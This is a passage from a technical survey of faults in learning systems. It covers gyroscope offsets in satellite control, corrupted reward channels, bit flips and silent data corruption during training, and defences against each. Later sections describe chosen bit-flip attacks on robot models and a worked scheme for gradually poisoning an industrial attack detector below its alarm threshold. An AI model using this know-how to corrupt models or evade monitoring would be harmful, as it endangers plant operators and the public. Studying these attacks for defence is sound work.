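A noisy reading skews the torque for a tenth of a second, and the next reading is as likely to skew it the other way. The satellite's inertia smooths out these errors. Training also averages out the noise, because similar situations recur. In the scalar example, noise on the starting state made the controller too weak. But here the noise was small compared with the spin rates the satellite could reach, and the agent learned from the results of its actions instead of from fitted coefficients.

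An offset does not cancel in this way. A reading of 0.1°/s may mean that the satellite is turning at that rate, or that it is still and the gyroscope is wrong. A policy that receives only the current observation must respond to both cases identically.

Zhang, Peng and Bai suggest instead that the agent met too few offsets in training to learn their distribution. This is plausible, because if a training episode lasted as long as a 2,500-second test, two million steps would make only 80 episodes. The agent would then have met 80 sets of offsets, compared with two million draws of noise. Another of their experiments fits this explanation. An agent still learned to point the antenna correctly when its attitude readings were wrong by 15°, 18° and 21° about the three axes, a far larger error but one that was the same in every episode.

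However, seeing more offsets would not tell the policy which one it currently has. Whether it needs to know can be checked with a simple hand-written controller for one axis, which applies the torque

u = −kθ − c(ω + b),

where θ is the pointing error and k and c are fixed gains. The satellite comes to rest where θ = −(c/k)b. With c/k = 20 seconds, a reasonable setting for a satellite of this size, an offset of 0.1°/s leaves it pointing 2° off target, well within the 10° limit. This controller has no memory either, so lack of memory alone cannot explain the failure. The agent could in principle have found a rule like this one, and more training might have led it there.

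Memory would probably still help. The simulated satellite received its attitude separately from the gyroscope reading, so an agent that remembered earlier attitudes could work out its true rate of turn and subtract it from the reading to find the gyroscope's error. Gaudet, Linares and Furfaro (2019), in *Seeker based Adaptive Guidance via Reinforcement Meta-Learning*, trained a simulated asteroid lander with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. The network's weights stay fixed after training, but its internal values change during a manoeuvre and can reflect a sensor's bias. The lander coped with biased sensors and failed thrusters. *Adaptive Guidance and Integrated Navigation with Reinforcement Meta-Learning* (2019) compared policies with and without a recurrent layer in two spacecraft tasks, and the recurrent ones did better.

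The explanation that training included too few offsets remains untested. Zhang, Peng and Bai trained some agents with failed torque controls for four million steps, but they trained agents with gyroscope errors for only two million and did not try a policy with memory.

### Rewards that the agent misreads

The satellite's reward came mainly from its pointing angle, which the gyroscope did not measure, so the agent acted on bad readings but received correct rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyses the opposite case, in which the agent observes its state correctly but misreads its reward. In state s with true reward r, the agent observes C(s, r), which equals r if the channel works. In the paper's example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, so the robot observes the maximum reward of 1 there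 whatever the true reward.

Zero-mean noise in a reward averages out over repeated visits to a state, but the shower error does not. The agent also seeks out the falsely rewarded state, so that state makes up more and more of the data.

Everitt and colleagues demonstrated this on a grid of 25 squares. One goal square gave a true reward of 0.9, one corrupt square showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, and the others gave 0.1. They trained an agent with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. After a million steps, the agent's average observed reward was 0.92, but its average true reward was below 0.01 because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square.

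They also prove that, without some assumption about the corruption, no agent can reliably do better. For any world with true reward r between 0 and 1, there is another with true reward 1 − r and a different corruption that produces exactly the same observations. A policy that does well in one world does badly in the other. The household robot therefore can't tell from its observations whether the false reward is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes.

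Limiting the number of corrupt states is not enough to protect an ordinary agent. Everitt and colleagues construct cases with only two corrupt states in which the agent does almost as badly as possible, even if it treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. An agent can do better by picking at random among all the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of heading for the highest. This method depends on good states outnumbering corrupt ones. With four goal squares on the grid, it raised the average true reward to between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold, though results varied widely between runs. With one goal square, the best average was 0.38.

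### Walking robots with a biased training signal

In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) corrupted the training of two simulated robots that had already learned to walk, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker. Each robot trained for a million steps on correct rewards, then for another 250,000 to one million steps on a corrupted training signal. During this second phase, the researchers regularly tested the robot with the correct reward. They repeated every run with five random seeds.

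One experiment subtracted 1 from every reward. Hopper's true return, its total reward over an episode, had averaged 3,193. It was 36% below that average after 250,000 steps of exposure, 38% below after 500,000, 30% below after 750,000 and 42% below after a million, so longer exposure did not always do more damage.

Subtracting 1 from every reward probably reduced performance in Hopper because an episode ends when the robot falls. Falling also ends the deductions, so the shift makes staying upright less worthwhile. If episodes never ended, the shift would leave the ranking of policies unchanged. The researchers did not test this explanation. They also compared each robot with its own earlier performance, not with robots trained on correct rewards for the same total time, so some of the decline may be ordinary fluctuation.

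In a second experiment, the researchers kept the rewards correct but, with probability p, reversed the sign of the advantage, the learning method's estimate of how much better an action turned out than expected. Training therefore discouraged some good actions and encouraged some bad ones. The table shows the loss of true return, where negative numbers are gains.

| Robot | p | 250,000 steps | 500,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
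|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.3 | 8.9% | −1.3% | 20.7% |
| Hopper | 0.5 | 52.6% | 55.9% | 84.3% |
| Hopper | 0.7 | 89.3% | 95.2% | 98.4% |
| Walker | 0.3 | −5.5% | −8.6% | −14.5% |
| Walker | 0.5 | 10.4% | 30.4% | 43.7% |
| Walker | 0.7 | 49.9% | 86.1% | 98.1% |

On average, the reversals multiply the signal by 1 − 2p, the same factor as for randomly flipped labels. At p = 0.3, the average signal keeps its direction and 40% of its strength, and Walker even improved. At p = 0.5, the average signal is zero, and random updates gradually erase what the robot had learned. At p = 0.7, the average signal is reversed, so the robot learns to walk badly.

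Throughout training, the policy updates stayed a normal-looking size and the calculations never diverged numerically. An engineer who checked only for those signs would have thought training was healthy. Zhang, Ren and colleagues acknowledge that active updates do not prove that learning had settled, so they have not fully established the "stable" in their title for the robots.

The damage would also have been visible in an ordinary log of returns. In the second experiment the rewards were correct, so the log would have shown the decline. In the first, the logged returns would have dropped abruptly when the deductions began. The grid experiment is a better example of a hidden error, because its log would have shown an excellent average of 0.92. No sensor failed in the walking runs. The researchers injected the errors at strengths they chose, so the results do not indicate how often real faults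 of this size occur.

### Calibration, redundancy and repair

Calibration compares a sensor with an independent reference. For one gyroscope axis, a reading at rest gives the offset, and a reading on a turntable of known speed gives the scale. *An Efficient Calibration Method for Triaxial Gyroscope* (2021) describes a way to find the offset and scale of all three axes from six observations. For cheap gyroscopes, it gives a typical scale factor of 0.8 to 1.2 and a typical offset of up to 0.1 radians per second (5.7°/s) in either direction. The upper limit for the offset is nearly 60 times the typical offset that made the satellite agent fail.

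A sensor that drifts needs repeated calibration. *What changes after deployment?* (2026), a survey of learning on small devices, attributes drift to ageing, temperature and mechanical stress. It describes a pressure sensor that keeps correcting itself during use from occasional reference measurements. If no such measurements exist, software can compare the distribution of recent readings with that of readings recorded when the sensor was known to be good, as in *Correcting Sensor-Induced Distribution Drift with Wasserstein Adversarial Learning* (2026). However, a real change in the process may look like a change in the sensor.

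Reference measurements help most when they are taken where the model is wrong. Zhang, Ren and colleagues built an artificial search problem in which a model wrongly ranked one region above another in 19 runs. Adding five correct measurements near the undervalued region fixed the ranking in all 19 runs, while adding ten at random locations fixed it in none. The researchers knew where to measure, but an engineer with an undiagnosed fault may not.

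Redundant sensors can reveal an error without an outside reference. If two sensors disagree, something is wrong, and three sensors can outvote one bad reading. Everitt and colleagues prove a similar result for rewards. If at most q states are corrupt, an agent can learn the true reward of any state that it can assess from more than 2q states, or from a single state known to be safe. For example, the household robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Voting fails if the sensors share a fault. *Physical AI* warns that several estimates based on the same wrong calibration can agree and all be wrong, and an attacker who falsifies several sensors together can make them agree in the same way.

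Designers can also train a policy on many different sensor errors, but the satellite agent trained on varied offsets and still failed. Variety helps more when the policy can identify which case it is in. The asteroid lander could infer this from its memory. Akhare, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls*, instead supply the information directly. They note that policies for controlling air or water flow usually need retraining after even a slight change in sensor position. Their network receives the sensor positions as an extra input, so one policy can work with many layouts. An undetected offset can't be supplied this way because nobody knows its value.

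*Physical AI* recommends repairing drifting hardware before retraining, and the scalar example showed that a controller fitted to a faulty sensor can become unstable once the sensor is repaired. But repair is not always possible, especially in orbit. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) tested a simulated running robot with a shifted joint reading, as might follow a hard impact. The robot could not move with learning switched off, but with it switched on, two versions of the policy recovered almost their original performance. The method also recovered from the complete loss of a sensor.

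Such recovery depends on what the remaining measurements reveal. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) points out that when drift corrupts a robot's internal estimate, it also makes later observations less useful for correcting that estimate. A team that must let a robot adapt to a broken sensor should keep the old weights so it can restore them if someone later fixes the sensor.

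## Memory and processor faults during training, in drones and data centres

The satellite's gyroscope sent false readings to a computer that worked properly. In other cases, the readings are right but the computer corrupts a number while storing it or calculating with it. If this happens to a weight during training, the fault alters the policy itself.

### How a bit flips

A computer stores a number as a row of bits, each 0 or 1, and a memory cell holds each bit as an electrical state. A particle from a cosmic ray or a dip in the supply voltage can flip a bit. This fault is transient because the cell still works and will hold the next value correctly. A manufacturing defect or wear can also fix a cell permanently at 0 or 1. Such a stuck bit causes an error only when the correct value is the opposite one.

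The damage from a faulty bit depends on its position. Suppose a network stores each weight as an 8-bit whole number of steps of 0.01. In two's complement, the usual code for whole numbers that can be negative, the positions are worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, from left to right. The bits 00000101 mean 4 + 1 = 5 steps, so the weight is 0.05.

| Worth of the flipped bit | Stored number | Weight |
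|---|---|---|
| No flip | 5 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 21 | 0.21 |
| 64 | 69 | 0.69 |
| −128 | −123 | −1.23 |

Flipping the last bit has little more effect than rounding, while flipping the first changes the weight by 1.28 and reverses its sign. The effect of a stuck bit also depends on its position, and on whether it is stuck at 0 or 1. Only two of the eight bits in 00000101 are 1, so a bit stuck at 0 can change this weight by at most 0.04. A bit stuck at 1 changes the weight if it is in any of the other six positions, which include the two largest.

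The bit error rate is the share of stored or transmitted bits that are wrong. At a rate of 0.1%, a network with 10,000 8-bit weights has about 80 wrong bits, and about ten of these are the first bit of a weight.

### A maze with faulty memory

*Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) is the first comprehensive study of hardware faults in reinforcement learning. Its simpler task is a grid world, a maze of squares in which an agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a trap and 0 for any other move. The agent learned by Q-learning, as did the agent with the corrupt reward square. One version kept an estimated value for every move from every square in a table, while the other computed these values with a neural network. Both stored 8-bit numbers.

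The researchers imitated transient faults by flipping random bits during one episode of a training run of about 1,000. They imitated permanent faults by holding random bits at 0 or 1 throughout the run. They repeated each setting 1,000 times and measured how often the trained agent reached the goal.

Late faults did more harm than early ones. At low error rates, flips in early episodes hardly changed the final success rate, while flips near the end could ruin it. An agent that loses its estimates early loses little and has hundreds of episodes to rebuild them. It is also still exploring, so it often tries a random move instead of the one it rates best. Designers usually reduce exploration as training proceeds, so if a late flip makes a bad move look good, the agent keeps making that move and seldom tries the alternative. In a few runs, flips raised the success rate, perhaps because a small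 disturbance worked like extra exploration.

The neural network recovered faster than the table. After flips in the 900th episode, further training brought both back above 95% success, but the table needed about twice as many episodes. Wan and colleagues credit the network's more advanced optimisation. The way each version stores its estimates probably contributes too. Q-learning corrects the value of a move after the agent has made it, shifting the estimate towards

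r + γ max Q(next square),

the reward plus the discounted value of the best move from the next square. In a table, this repairs one entry, and an entry that is falsely low may wait a long time because the agent avoids that move. In a network, all squares share the same weights, so practice anywhere in the maze can correct a damaged one.

Stuck bits generally did no more damage than transient flips, even though they were permanent. If they corrupted the value of a square on the agent's usual path, the agent found another path. The exception was the network with bits stuck at 1, whose training failed at an error rate of only 0.2%, whereas bits stuck at 0 had a negligible effect at rates up to 0.7%.

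The researchers explain this difference by counting bits. The network's weights contained 7.17 zeros for every 1, so a bit stuck at 1 is wrong about 88% of the time and a bit stuck at 0 only about 12%. With 0.2% of bits stuck at 1, about 0.18% of all bits are wrong, compared with below 0.09% when 0.7% are stuck at 0. The errors also differ in size, because an extra 1 in a high position turns a small weight into a large one, and large weights dominate the network's output. The two kinds of stuck bit did similar damage in the table because it had only 3.18 zeros for every 1, its values covered a wider range, and most squares were not on the final path.

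This explanation may not apply to every network. In two's complement, small negative numbers are mostly ones (−5 is 11111011), so for small negative weights a bit stuck at 0 is more harmful than a bit stuck at 1. In this encoding, a ratio of 7.17 zero bits to each one bit implies that most of the weights were zero or positive. A network with few zero weights and equal numbers of small positive and small negative weights should be about equally sensitive to both kinds of stuck bit.

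### Restoring exploration and checking ranges

When too many bits were stuck, another 1,000 episodes of training did not clearly improve the policy and sometimes made it worse. By then the agent explored too little to discover which of its values were wrong. Wan and colleagues therefore raise exploration again when the rewards suggest a fault. If the total reward drops by more than 25% within 50 episodes, their program treats the fault as transient and adds random moves in proportion to the drop. If the reward remains below half its maximum after exploration has settled, the program treats the fault as permanent, resets exploration to its initial level and then reduces it more slowly.

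With this remedy, almost all transient faults before the 800th episode became harmless, and the damage from permanent faults fell by 10%. The method suits simulators better than real machines, because a random move does no harm in a simulated maze but may crash a flying drone. It also relies on a correct reward, since a short-circuited reward sensor would hide the drop in reward.

The second task was to fly a simulated drone through indoor scenes for as long as possible without a collision. The drone used a single camera image to choose among 25 movements. The researchers first trained its network offline, then retrained the last two layers in the new scene and inserted faults during this second stage. As in the maze, late bit flips and high error rates shortened the flights most, and bits stuck at 1 at a rate of 0.1% did severe damage, while bits stuck at 0 did moderate damage.

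The researchers also flipped bits in the finished network. A flip in a stored weight affects every camera frame until the computer reloads the weights, whereas a flip in a camera picture affects only that frame. Among three 16-bit number formats, with 4, 7 or 10 bits for the whole-number part, the one with 4 withstood flips best. Flipping its highest bit after the sign changes a weight by 8, compared with 512 in the format with 10. The weights were small enough for the narrowest format, so the extra range of the other two only allowed larger errors.

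Large errors are also the easiest to catch. A range check records the smallest and largest weight in each layer after training, adds a margin of 10%, and skips any calculation with a weight outside those limits. In the 8-bit example, if all the weights in a layer lie between −0.3 and 0.3, the check catches flips in the three highest positions of the weight 0.05 and misses the other five. When bits flipped in trained networks, the check doubled the success rate in the maze and lengthened the drone's flights by 39%, while adding less than 3% to the running time. The check is harder to use during training, when weights legitimately move outside their earlier range.

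### Drones that learn together

A group of drones can pool what it learns without sharing its pictures. Each drone trains its own copy of the policy and sends the weights to a server, which averages them and sends the result back. Engineers call this federated learning. Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2022), in *FRL-FI*, injected transient faults into such a system, with twelve agents in mazes and four simulated drones. For drone i among n, the server computes the new weights as

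θᵢ′ = αθᵢ + [(1 − α)/(n − 1)] Σ θⱼ,

where the sum covers all the other drones. As training proceeds, α approaches 1/n and the result becomes a plain average.

The formula shows why a fault in the server does more harm than one in a drone. If a flip changes one drone's copy of a weight by e, the average changes by only e/n, a quarter of the error with four drones and a twelfth with twelve. Averaging also brings the faulty drone's weight back towards those of the healthy drones. A flip in the server after the averaging reaches the drones in full, because it is not averaged with any healthy copies. In the experiments, server faults reduced the success rate and the flight distance more than drone faults did. Even so, the group with a faulty server did better than a faulty agent learning alone, because its policy had learned from many environments.

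When the researchers had the drones communicate with the server only half or a third as often late in training, faults in a drone did more damage because the drone received corrections less often. Server faults did less damage because the server had fewer chances to spread them.

The system repairs server faults using a checkpoint, a saved copy of the server's weights that it updates every five exchanges. If one drone's rewards drop by more than 25% for a set number of episodes, it receives the server's copy. If more than half of the drones show this drop, the server returns to its checkpoint. This method kept the success rate in the mazes above 96% and the flight distance above 712 metres, close to the levels without faults.

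The checkpoint has to be saved before the fault occurs. In the maze tests, the alarm sounded only after 50 bad episodes in a row, and the agents exchanged weights after every episode. A server that kept renewing its only checkpoint would overwrite it about ten times before the alarm sounded, losing the good copy. A working system therefore has to stop renewing the checkpoint as soon as rewards begin to drop, or keep several older copies.

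Wan and colleagues compared their protection with the traditional remedy of three computers that vote. Their own methods added less than 2.7% to the running time. Tripling the hardware shortened the safe flight distance by 9.3% on a larger drone and by 87.8% on the small DJI Spark, because the extra weight and power use slow the drone. These figures come from a performance model, and no real drone flew in either study.

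### Larger models on robot hardware

Many robots now use a large language model to plan and a smaller network to control movement. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines how hardware errors affect such a pair, with the aim of saving energy. A chip uses much less power at a lower voltage, but its circuits then switch more slowly and may pass on a result before it has settled. The highest bits tend to go wrong first because they wait for carries from the lower ones.

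The main test system plays the computer game Minecraft. Its planner breaks an order such as "obtain an iron sword" into subtasks, and its controller carries out each one over hundreds of steps. Task success collapsed when about 2 in 100 million bits in the planner's calculations were wrong. The controller withstood errors until about 1 in 10,000 bits was wrong, a rate 5,000 times higher.

Errors harm the planner more than the controller for two reasons. A bad plan misdirects hundreds of steps, whereas the controller can correct a bad step at the next one. The planner is also a large language model, which produces a few values far larger than the rest and then rescales whole groups of values by their average size, so one big error distorts every value in its group. The controller's values are more even, so a single error shifts the scale less.

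A circuit that replaces impossibly large results with zero removed the worst errors. Combining it with rearranged planner weights and a voltage that rises for delicate steps saved 40.6% of the computing energy on average without reducing task success. Xie and colleagues injected errors only during operation, so the study is about the robot's decisions. Its results apply to learning only if the robot later trains on its own recordings.

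### Silent errors in data centres

Data centres train large models on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once. GPU memory stores extra check bits with each number so the hardware can repair one flipped bit and detect two. But Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that check bits do not protect the arithmetic. If a circuit multiplies wrongly, the memory stores the wrong product with valid check bits. A wrong result that raises no error signal is called silent data corruption.

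Several operators have published how often silent data corruption disrupts training. Altenbernd and colleagues report that Google met such disruptions every week or two while training its Gemini models, and that Meta counted six in 54 days of training Llama 3. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) puts those Meta incidents at 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions. For another job, which used about 32,000 GPUs, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) attributes 37 interruptions, or 5.5%, to a category that combines silent corruption with other numerical errors.

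The most detailed figures come from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a detector through 35 million GPU-hours of training and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. That is one in 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on a job with 10,000 GPUs. Meta's six incidents on up to 16,000 GPUs amount to one in at most 3.5 million GPU-hours. ByteDance may have had worse hardware, but it also searched more thoroughly, and most of the incidents it found did not trigger the usual alarms.

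All 18 came from permanent defects, but these caused errors only intermittently. In 50 training runs of a small language model on one faulty GPU, all with identical settings, only one went visibly wrong. Whether an error appears can depend on the exact numbers that pass through the damaged circuit. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from the same company. Tests before deployment had revealed only a quarter of the cases, and 40% appeared after around a year of use, which suggests wear.

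Synthetic stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices. Lei and colleagues report that the chip maker's own diagnostic suite finds about 70% but takes hours per GPU. Both kinds of test can miss a defect that appears only with the real job's data.

### What a faulty GPU does to a model

Researchers can study the damage by training models on faulty hardware or by simulating its faults. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compares training on healthy machines with training on faulty ones that a cloud operator had withdrawn from service. Faulty machines produce realistic errors, but researchers cannot choose where or when they occur.

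Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, combined both approaches. They simulated permanent defects in the circuit design of an NVIDIA H100 GPU, recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output, and replayed these patterns in software while training two small language models on 16 GPUs, one of which played the faulty device. They completed 7,664 training runs and varied how often the defect became active, from one step in a thousand to every step. The runs went wrong in four ways:

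- In the mildest pattern, the loss (the model's average prediction error) jumped and then returned to normal.
- With more frequent faults, the jumps came too close together for recovery, and the loss kept rising.
- In some runs the loss rose slowly without any jump or invalid number.
- In others the loss looked normal while the weights moved steadily away from those of a fault-free run.

In the last pattern, some models with a normal loss still scored lower on reading tests, so an engineer who watched only the loss would have accepted them.

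The effect of a flipped bit depends on the number format. Training normally uses floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign, a fraction and an exponent that sets the scale. According to *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), flipping bit j of the exponent, counting from 0, multiplies the number by 2 to the power 2ʲ if the bit was 0, and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. In the common 16-bit format BF16, which has eight exponent bits, flipping the highest one turns 0.05 into about 1.7 × 10³⁷, while flipping the last bit of the fraction changes it by half a percent. In the 8-bit whole-number example, a flip could change the value by at most 1.28.

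The table shows Tyagi and colleagues' results for the smaller model. "Changed" means that the model's ability to predict text differed by more than 1% from a fault-free model's.

| Format | Unchanged | Changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits, 5 for the exponent) | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 (16 bits, 8 for the exponent) | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

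Training in the 8-bit format crashed most often but almost never produced a worse model without warning. A crash wastes computing time, but a model with undetected damage may go into service, so the 8-bit format may be the safest if someone monitors training. Tyagi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the range of each format, but their explanation is inconsistent because they credit FP16 with a wide range and BF16 has a wider one. The percentages also depend on the mix of faults they chose, so they are not estimates of how often real runs fail.

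Early faults did more damage than late ones in these runs, the opposite of the maze result. The two findings are compatible because training has time to recover from an early transient flip, whereas a permanent defect corrupts more steps the earlier it starts. Tyagi and colleagues think that a model is also more sensitive early in training, but their comparison does not separate sensitivity from length of exposure. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, which used real faulty hardware, links the harm strongly to how stable the training is.

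Altenbernd and colleagues flipped chosen bits inside multiplication instructions on a single GPU. Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect. A small model's final loss rose with the frequency of faults, from 4.30 without faults to 4.33 with a fault in one step out of 100, 4.77 with one in 10, and 7.38 with a fault in every step.

Studies differ on which part of a training step is most vulnerable. Each step has a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change. Altenbernd and colleagues found the forward pass robust and the backward pass fragile. Tyagi and colleagues found that faults in the forward pass caused many crashes, while errors in the proposed weight changes had little effect. This was partly because averaging over 16 GPUs diluted the errors, as it does for drones. The defects Tyagi and colleagues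 studied corrupted whole blocks of numbers, which may explain part of the difference.

Xia and colleagues also report that the size of the initial disturbance poorly predicts lasting harm. Faults in the calculations that decide which earlier words the model attends to barely changed the loss at first but caused the largest deviation at the end. Faults in most other parts of the forward pass caused large jumps in the loss that faded.

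### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to skip an update when the loss becomes NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for an invalid calculation such as infinity minus infinity. In the FP16 experiments, this allowed many runs to recover that would otherwise have crashed. However, it cannot catch an error that produces a wrong but valid number, and some of the FP16 models that survived were still far worse than normal.

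Altenbernd and colleagues watch for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates and repeat any suspicious step. In their tests, models of three sizes trained this way reached the same loss as in fault-free runs, while unprotected runs of 10,000 steps lost the equivalent of 3,000 to 4,000 steps of progress. However, they switched the fault off during the repeated step, and a real defect could recur.

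Xia and colleagues calculate the most sensitive part of the forward pass twice and compare the results. For the backward pass, they use the exponent rule by multiplying all gradients, the numbers that specify the weight changes, by 2¹⁵ and dividing by the same factor before the update. In BF16, a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ has the exponent bits 01101011, and the scaled one has 01111010. The fourth bit from the left is now 1 instead of 0, so flipping it makes the gradient 65,536 times smaller instead of larger. This is safer because a gradient that shrinks to almost nothing only removes one small correction, while one that explodes can wreck the model. Flips in some other bits, including the highest, remain dangerous.

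Lei and colleagues check the multiplications. If C = AB for tables of numbers A, B and C, then the row sums of C must equal A multiplied by the row sums of B, which is far quicker to calculate than the whole product. Their system repeats suspicious calculations when the GPU would otherwise be idle.

Zheng and colleagues' system is used after an engineer has noticed something odd. It gives two halves of the cluster the same data, finds where the results first differ, and removes the faulty part so that training can resume within an hour. They estimate that ordinary replay would take about as much computing as three complete training runs to find a GPU that errs visibly in one step out of 10,000. By the time anyone noticed such a fault, it would have contaminated ten or more checkpoints.

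| Defence | Extra running time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Skip updates when the loss is NaN | Almost none | Misses wrong but valid numbers |
| Repeat steps with unusual updates (Altenbernd and colleagues) | About 1% | A permanent defect may recur in the repeat |
| Double calculation and scaling (Xia and colleagues) | 1.7% to 6.8% | Assumes transient faults |
| Row-sum checks and similar tests (Lei and colleagues) | 0.86% | Other methods found one incident that it missed |
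| Replay on two halves of the cluster (Zheng and colleagues) | 3% during the search | Starts only after a visible problem |

The overheads were measured on different models and machines. When Xia and colleagues tried the method of Altenbernd and colleagues on their own models, it increased running time by 11% to 12% instead of 1%, and with sparse faults it removed only about two fifths of the damage.

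### From language models to robots

All of these training studies used language models, so applying their results to robots is an inference. A flipped exponent bit should change a number by the same factor in a vision-language-action model, because these models consist largely of the same kind of network and train on the same kind of chip. The effect on behaviour is less certain, because a robot's errors change what it observes next. The reading tests suggest that a normal training loss would not be enough to show that a robot model is undamaged, and that engineers should also test it on tasks.

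Most robot training is also much smaller. At ByteDance's rate, silent corruption would affect about one in 700 week-long training runs on 16 GPUs. But the risk is uneven, because a laboratory with a defective GPU may have corrupted runs repeatedly. A robotics team that starts from a large language model also inherits any damage from that model's much longer training.

### Why chosen flips do more harm than random ones

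An attacker with access to a machine's memory may be able to flip bits deliberately. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied this in robot models that had already been trained, whereas a backdoor from poisoned data is learned during training. In simulation, one model still succeeded in 80% of its attempts after 300 random flips, compared with 88% before, but a handful of chosen flips reduced its success to zero. Some other designs needed 100 or more. A model with 7 billion 8-bit weights holds 56 billion bits, most of them in low positions or in weights that hardly affect any particular movement. Random flips mostly land on these bits, and the few that matter push the robot in different directions and partly cancel. An attacker who knows the model can choose influential bits that all push the robot the same way, and the closed loop repeats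 the error at every step. Because the influential bits are concentrated in a few weights, a defender can protect those weights selectively. In one model, protecting about 5% of the weights raised the number of chosen flips needed to disrupt its movements from 3 to 100.

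## A poisoned attack detector for a water treatment plant

Flipping chosen bits requires access to a machine's memory, but when a system retrains on its own measurements, control of a single sensor can be enough to corrupt what it learns. Researchers have studied this in software that monitors industrial plants for signs of attack. In this case, only the detector is learned, and fixed rules control the pumps and valves. The poisoning keeps the detector from raising an alarm while false sensor readings cause those rules to operate the equipment incorrectly.

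### The plant and its detector

In an industrial control system, sensors send level, flow and pressure readings to a local controller, a small computer that switches pumps and valves when a reading crosses a set limit. An operator station displays the state of the plant, and a server stores the readings. The detector usually runs on the same protected network as the operator station.

Much of the research uses data from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a scaled-down treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design that purifies water in six stages. Its public dataset records 51 sensor readings and equipment states every second over seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. In a typical attack, the attacker falsifies a tank's level reading. If the reading is too low, the controller keeps letting water in and the tank overflows. If it is too high, the tank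 runs dry, which can damage a pump.

The detectors described here are mostly autoencoders, neural networks that compress a short sequence of readings into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the readings from them. An autoencoder trains only on normal data, so it learns the regularities that make compression possible. For example, it learns that the water level rises while water flows in and the outlet pump is off. When readings break these regularities, it reconstructs them poorly. The difference between a reading and its reconstruction is called the residual. The detector raises an alarm if the largest residual among all the signals stays above a threshold for a short time, so a single spike does not set it off.

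Suppose a tank's level runs from 0 (empty) to 1 (full) and the alarm threshold is 0.2. The inlet valve has been open for a while, and the detector reconstructs a level of 0.8. A true reading of 0.78 leaves a residual of 0.02, which is below the threshold, but a false reading of 0.3 leaves a residual of 0.5 and sets off the alarm.

### How retraining lets an attacker in

A plant's normal behaviour changes over months, which engineers call concept drift. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) cites a comparison of two datasets from the same testbed, in which drift had made a detector trained on the older data useless. Operators therefore retrain detectors on recent readings. Leaving out readings that raised an alarm keeps sudden attacks out of the training data, but an attack can still enter it through changes gradual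 enough not to raise an alarm.

Suppose a simplified detector predicts a single level for the situation above, and each retraining moves that prediction halfway towards the latest false reading. A false reading of 0.6 is just within the threshold, and retraining on it lowers the prediction from 0.8 to 0.7. A reading of 0.5 now passes and lowers the prediction to 0.6, and a reading of 0.4 then lowers it to 0.5. After these three rounds, a reading of 0.3, which would have set off the alarm at the start, passes. With a threshold of 0.1, the same attack would take eight rounds.

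The attacker must keep the poisoned readings from raising an alarm without causing normal readings to raise one. The simplified attack fails the second requirement because once the prediction has fallen to 0.5, a true reading of 0.8 leaves a residual of 0.3, which exceeds the threshold of 0.2. A single prediction can be within the threshold of both the true and false levels only if they are at most 0.4 apart. An autoencoder is more flexible because its reconstruction depends on the readings it receives, so it can learn to reproduce both levels. But its capacity is limited, and the flow and pump signals must still be consistent with the false level.

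The false values here arrive as live readings and have to pass the detector first, whereas the attacker who poisoned the controller design data rewrote stored records. A slowly drifting sensor, like the satellite's gyroscope, could shift a detector in the same way without an attacker.

### Two studies with opposite conclusions

The first study of this attack on neural-network detectors appeared in February 2020, and the second that December. Both assume an attacker who controls one sensor and knows its past values but cannot enter the protected network, so the controller and the detector receive the same false readings. The attacker also knows the detector's weights, training method and retraining schedule. Kravchik and colleagues defend this strong assumption on the grounds that states often sponsor attacks on industrial systems. They add that redundant sensors protect against faults but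 not targeted attacks, because the sensors usually sit in the same place and come from the same supplier.

Both studies used two methods to construct the false readings. One moved the readings towards the attack in the largest steps the detector would accept. The other estimated how each change in the readings would alter the retrained weights, and used that estimate to choose the next change.

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tried to poison a detector so that it would miss ten SWaT attacks, each of which falsified a sensor. They left out five others because the sensors had behaved too differently in the training and attack recordings. They could not hide any of the ten attacks at its recorded size, but they could hide four after reducing the false values. One of the four needed no poison because its residual was already below the threshold, and the others needed only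 one or two poisoned sequences. Adding two related signals to the detector stopped three of the four, and halving the threshold stopped the last. They concluded that such detectors are hard to manipulate, perhaps because the laws of physics tie the signals together closely.

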